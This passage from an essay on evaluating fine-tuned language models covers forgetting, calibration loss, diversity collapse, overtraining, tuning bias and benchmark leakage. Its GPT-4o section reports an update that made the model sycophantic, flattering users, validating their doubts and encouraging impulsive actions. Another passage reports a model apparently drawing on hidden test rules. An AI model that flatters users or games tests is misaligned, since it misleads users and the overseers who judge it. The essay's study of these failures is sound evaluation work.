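| MATH-500 | written | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU | probabilities of the options | −0.4 | – | – |

A team that ran only MMLU would have found almost no harm. The models had learned to make every answer as brief as the training examples. Asked for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The protein-structure models' reasoning also shrank, to roughly half its length, but they lost far less accuracy.

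Some of the lost points reflect answer format. On BBH, the scoring script could not read 45% of answers, up from 6%. On IFEval, success fell by at least 55 points for instructions about structure or specific content and by 11 points for instructions about length, so short answers missing word counts do not fully explain the drop.

Shi and colleagues avoided most of the damage by having each original model answer 9,600 general instructions, then penalising the model during fine-tuning for departing from its original predictions on those answers. This cut average forgetting from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as they did without the penalty. If Shi and colleagues had tested only on MMLU, they would have had no reason to look for a remedy.

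### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its confidence implies. Accuracy cannot detect a loss of calibration, just as token accuracy cannot detect a loss of confidence, because both measure only whether the model's top choice is correct. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of two-option questions right. If it gives each chosen answer a probability of 0.60, it is well calibrated and its cross-entropy is 0.67. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 0.95 without changing any choice, accuracy is still 60%, but cross-entropy rises to 1.23.

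Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They sorted the probabilities each model gave the answer options into ten bands and measured the average gap between the probabilities in each band and the share of those options that were correct. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but the gap grew from 6.2 to 19.3 points. In the worst case, a small Gemma model, accuracy rose by 7.5 points and the gap grew from 6 to 38.

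All six models became less well calibrated, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but without a control arm it can't be tied to one training objective. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) finds that its method reduces but does not prevent the loss of calibration. Calibration matters most to people who use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. The output of a multiple-choice test often already includes the probabilities needed to measure it.

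### Variety

Most tests score one answer per question, so they don't show how much a model's answers vary. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from versions of Olmo 3 with seven billion weights. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measured variety as the average distance in meaning between the answers. The two fully trained assistants kept 34% and 38% of the original model's variety.

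In creative writing, a judge model rated the assistants' stories above the original model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories' variety score fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. A quality test would show a large improvement and would not detect that someone asking for ten different plots would get ten similar ones.

Some loss of variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer distinct wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the fall in variety remained, but on a programming test only 38% did. The loss is therefore partly an effect of better answers, to a degree that depends on the task.

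### Long documents and other languages

Questions in the standard tests are short, so they barely test whether a model can use a long document. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked mathematical reasoning and then asked them to find a piece of information hidden in a long text. On one version of the task, with 256,000 tokens of text, HypeNet-9B's success rate fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. The models' mathematical reasoning improved, as intended.

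Much of the loss in HypeNet comes from changes to the weights that determine where a few of its layers attend. HypeNet is a hybrid model, in which most layers use a substitute for attention that needs less computation, and only those few can retrieve distant text precisely. When Zhou and colleagues restored these weights to their original values and left the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged, the model recovered much of its ability to search long texts and kept most of its gain in reasoning. The study covers only hybrid models, so the damage may be much smaller in models that use ordinary attention throughout.

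A model can also lose a language without anyone noticing, because many checks are entirely in English. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. By the end of fine-tuning, coherent French context helped such a model predict French text only slightly more than it helped a model that had never seen French.

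### Damage that appears after further training

The timing of a check also matters. A score can dip and recover within one fine-tuning run, as Qwen3's did, and a model that looks better than another can fall behind it after the next stage of training.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights. The model's scores kept improving as pretraining went on. The researchers then fine-tuned several checkpoints on the same conversations, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and averaged three runs. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on ARC, and up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token model performed about as well as a checkpoint with half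 as much pretraining.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that long pretraining makes a model's weights more fragile. In its experiments, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models did more damage to text prediction in those with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, so the extra fragility can eventually outweigh the gains from longer pretraining.

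Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a model with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that doesn't rule it out for larger models. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per weight. If that ratio is what matters, a model seven times as large would reach the same point only at about 17 trillion tokens.

The later OLMo checkpoints had trained on more text, but also at lower learning rates, because all the checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was falling. The team removed this difference in an experiment on models with 15 to 90 million weights by ending each model's pretraining at a learning rate of zero. Longer pretraining still made the models more fragile.

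Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, nevertheless attribute much of the forgetting after fine-tuning to the falling learning rate. In SmolLM3, which trained at a constant rate before a final decay, this forgetting jumped just when the decay began. This is good evidence that the number of tokens doesn't explain everything. It doesn't fully account for the small-model experiment, although a longer run with a falling rate also contains more steps at low rates. Rofin and colleagues say their evidence doesn't prove causation, and they worked mostly with models of one to three billion weights.

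If they are right, skipping the decay should produce models that look worse at first and better later. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their eight-billion-weight model trained without decay scored 0.8 points below the best conventionally trained model before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above the best one afterwards. The order also reversed in a smaller model, and in both sizes when they added an intermediate stage of training.

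Each gap is small enough to be noise, but four reversals in the same direction are more convincing than one. However, the averages before and after fine-tuning come from different tests, so some of the reversal may be due to differences in what the tests measure. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports more generally that the best model after pretraining is not always the best after fine-tuning.

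These results concern the length and settings of pretraining, but a new loss term could also make a model easier or harder to train further. Anyone proposing such a term for pretraining could test this by fine-tuning the models trained with and without it on the same data, over the same range of learning rates, and then repeating the check.

### Settings tuned for one arm

Researchers usually tune their own method more than the control. Suppose they try five settings for their method and one for the control, and scores vary between settings with an SD of 1.5 points. If they keep the setting that scores best on the check's own tests, their method gains about 1.7 points by luck alone, enough to hide a loss of the same size.

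Training settings can greatly affect general ability while leaving the main training result almost unchanged. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), two versions of Qwen3-8B were trained for eight passes over the same data, one at a constant learning rate and one at a falling rate. Their validation losses on the new task were 0.13 and 0.14, but their IFEval scores were 0.15 and 0.39. The paper treats this single comparison as indicative only, but a gap that large would still exceed most of the effects that a no-harm check is meant to detect.

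Researchers can reassure readers that a comparison is fair by tuning the rival method harder than their own. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran a competing method at five or six learning rates and compared every result with a single run of its own method. Researchers can also reuse their settings on new cases. Shi and colleagues tuned theirs on two models in one subject area, then used them unchanged on a third model and a second area. Their lead over the best rival, measured as facts learned minus abilities forgotten, was 1.7 and 6.8 points where they had tuned and 5.2 to 24.1 points where they had not, so tuning can't explain the lead.

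Choosing a setting or checkpoint by its score on a test also inflates the reported score on that test. For each OLMo checkpoint, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that performed best on the fine-tuning task. For instruction following, they measured this with AlpacaEval, which they also report. They used the same procedure for every checkpoint, so the comparison is probably still fair, even if the AlpacaEval scores are a little too high. Researchers can avoid the problem by using half of the questions to make the choice and reporting scores on the other half.

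### Tasks chosen after the results

Suppose a training change lowers ten abilities by one point each, and the measured differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers run all ten tests but report only the five best results, the average reported difference will be about +0.1 points, even though all ten abilities declined and every reported number is accurate.

Readers can rarely tell whether researchers chose their tasks after seeing the results. The study of altered training text for 150-million-weight models openly kept its five tasks partly because their scores were in a plausible order. Springer and colleagues tested ten general abilities, but their headline graph averages only ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag, though they may have had good reasons for that. Publishing the list of tasks before the experiment would remove the doubt, and reporting every test run would remove most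 of it.

### Test questions in the training data

Training data can contain some of the test's questions. If a specialised dataset includes a tenth of them, and the model's accuracy on those rises from 60% to 100%, the overall score gains four points, enough to hide a drop of 4.4 points on the other questions. The effect is strongest when only the changed model was trained on the questions. A before-and-after comparison always has this weakness, because the starting model wasn't trained on the new data.

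Karouzos and colleagues looked for 13-token sequences shared between Olmo 3's post-training data and their 15 tasks. Overlap was at most 2% for nine tasks and between 7% and 30% for the other six, which include IFEval and HumanEval, two of the most common tests in no-harm checks. Ouyang, Cai and Hu included two large collections of existing language tasks, rewritten as instructions, in their long-document training, and they report no search for overlap with their five tests.

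Recent models show stronger signs of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined whether models solving programming tasks mention rules that appear only in the hidden tests. The judge flagged Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, on one. The paper also cites a benchmark on which scores drop sharply after small changes to familiar tasks. It helps to add a sample of test questions rewritten in this way to a no-harm check, because a model that has memorised the originals will do noticeably worse on the new versions.

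### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

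OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was tested before release. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small share of users received it in a trial. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

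More questions or more trial users would probably not have helped. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and the trial also used these ratings to judge the model. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on both, so the trial could not give independent evidence about that fault.

OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Researchers who test two new loss terms separately could miss a similar problem, so the final combination also needs testing.

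Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination could now block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers, and describe known limitations when it announces an update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the experts. That seems right, although it is easier to say in hindsight. Experts often have vague doubts about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not say how often it had rightly ignored such doubts before.

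### Is a cheap check still worth running?

No set of tests can cover everything a language model does, so it is unreasonable to reject a check only because it leaves something out. OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch every problem. A check that takes little compute can still catch severe failures, which are common enough to be worth looking for. A single run on one language task would have exposed BERT's collapse after training on sums, provided the task was not the sentiment test or WNLI.

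This is a good argument for running quick checks, but it doesn't justify a broad claim of no harm when they pass. It also doesn't settle which quick check to run. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the 45-point fall on IFEval would have been more than six standard errors with only 100 prompts, while even the full MMLU would have shown almost no change. For a fixed budget, several small tests of different kinds will usually catch more gross failures than one large test. They will miss subtler failures, since a 100-question test has an 80% chance of detecting a loss only when the loss is about eight points or more, even if only 10% of answers flip.

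The choice of tests should also depend on what the change does to the model. A model penalised for wrong digits should be tested on copying reference numbers, and one trained on short answers should be tested on long ones. A model trained on user ratings should be tested on whether it tells people they are wrong. None of these tests needs to take much time or compute.

Adding tests also increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a harmless change will fail at least one 64% of the time. Researchers can treat the first round as a screen and repeat any failed test with new questions and seeds. A company can also release a model gradually and withdraw it if users report problems, as OpenAI did within days. Researchers who publish a new loss function have no such safeguard, because other people may build it into models they never see.
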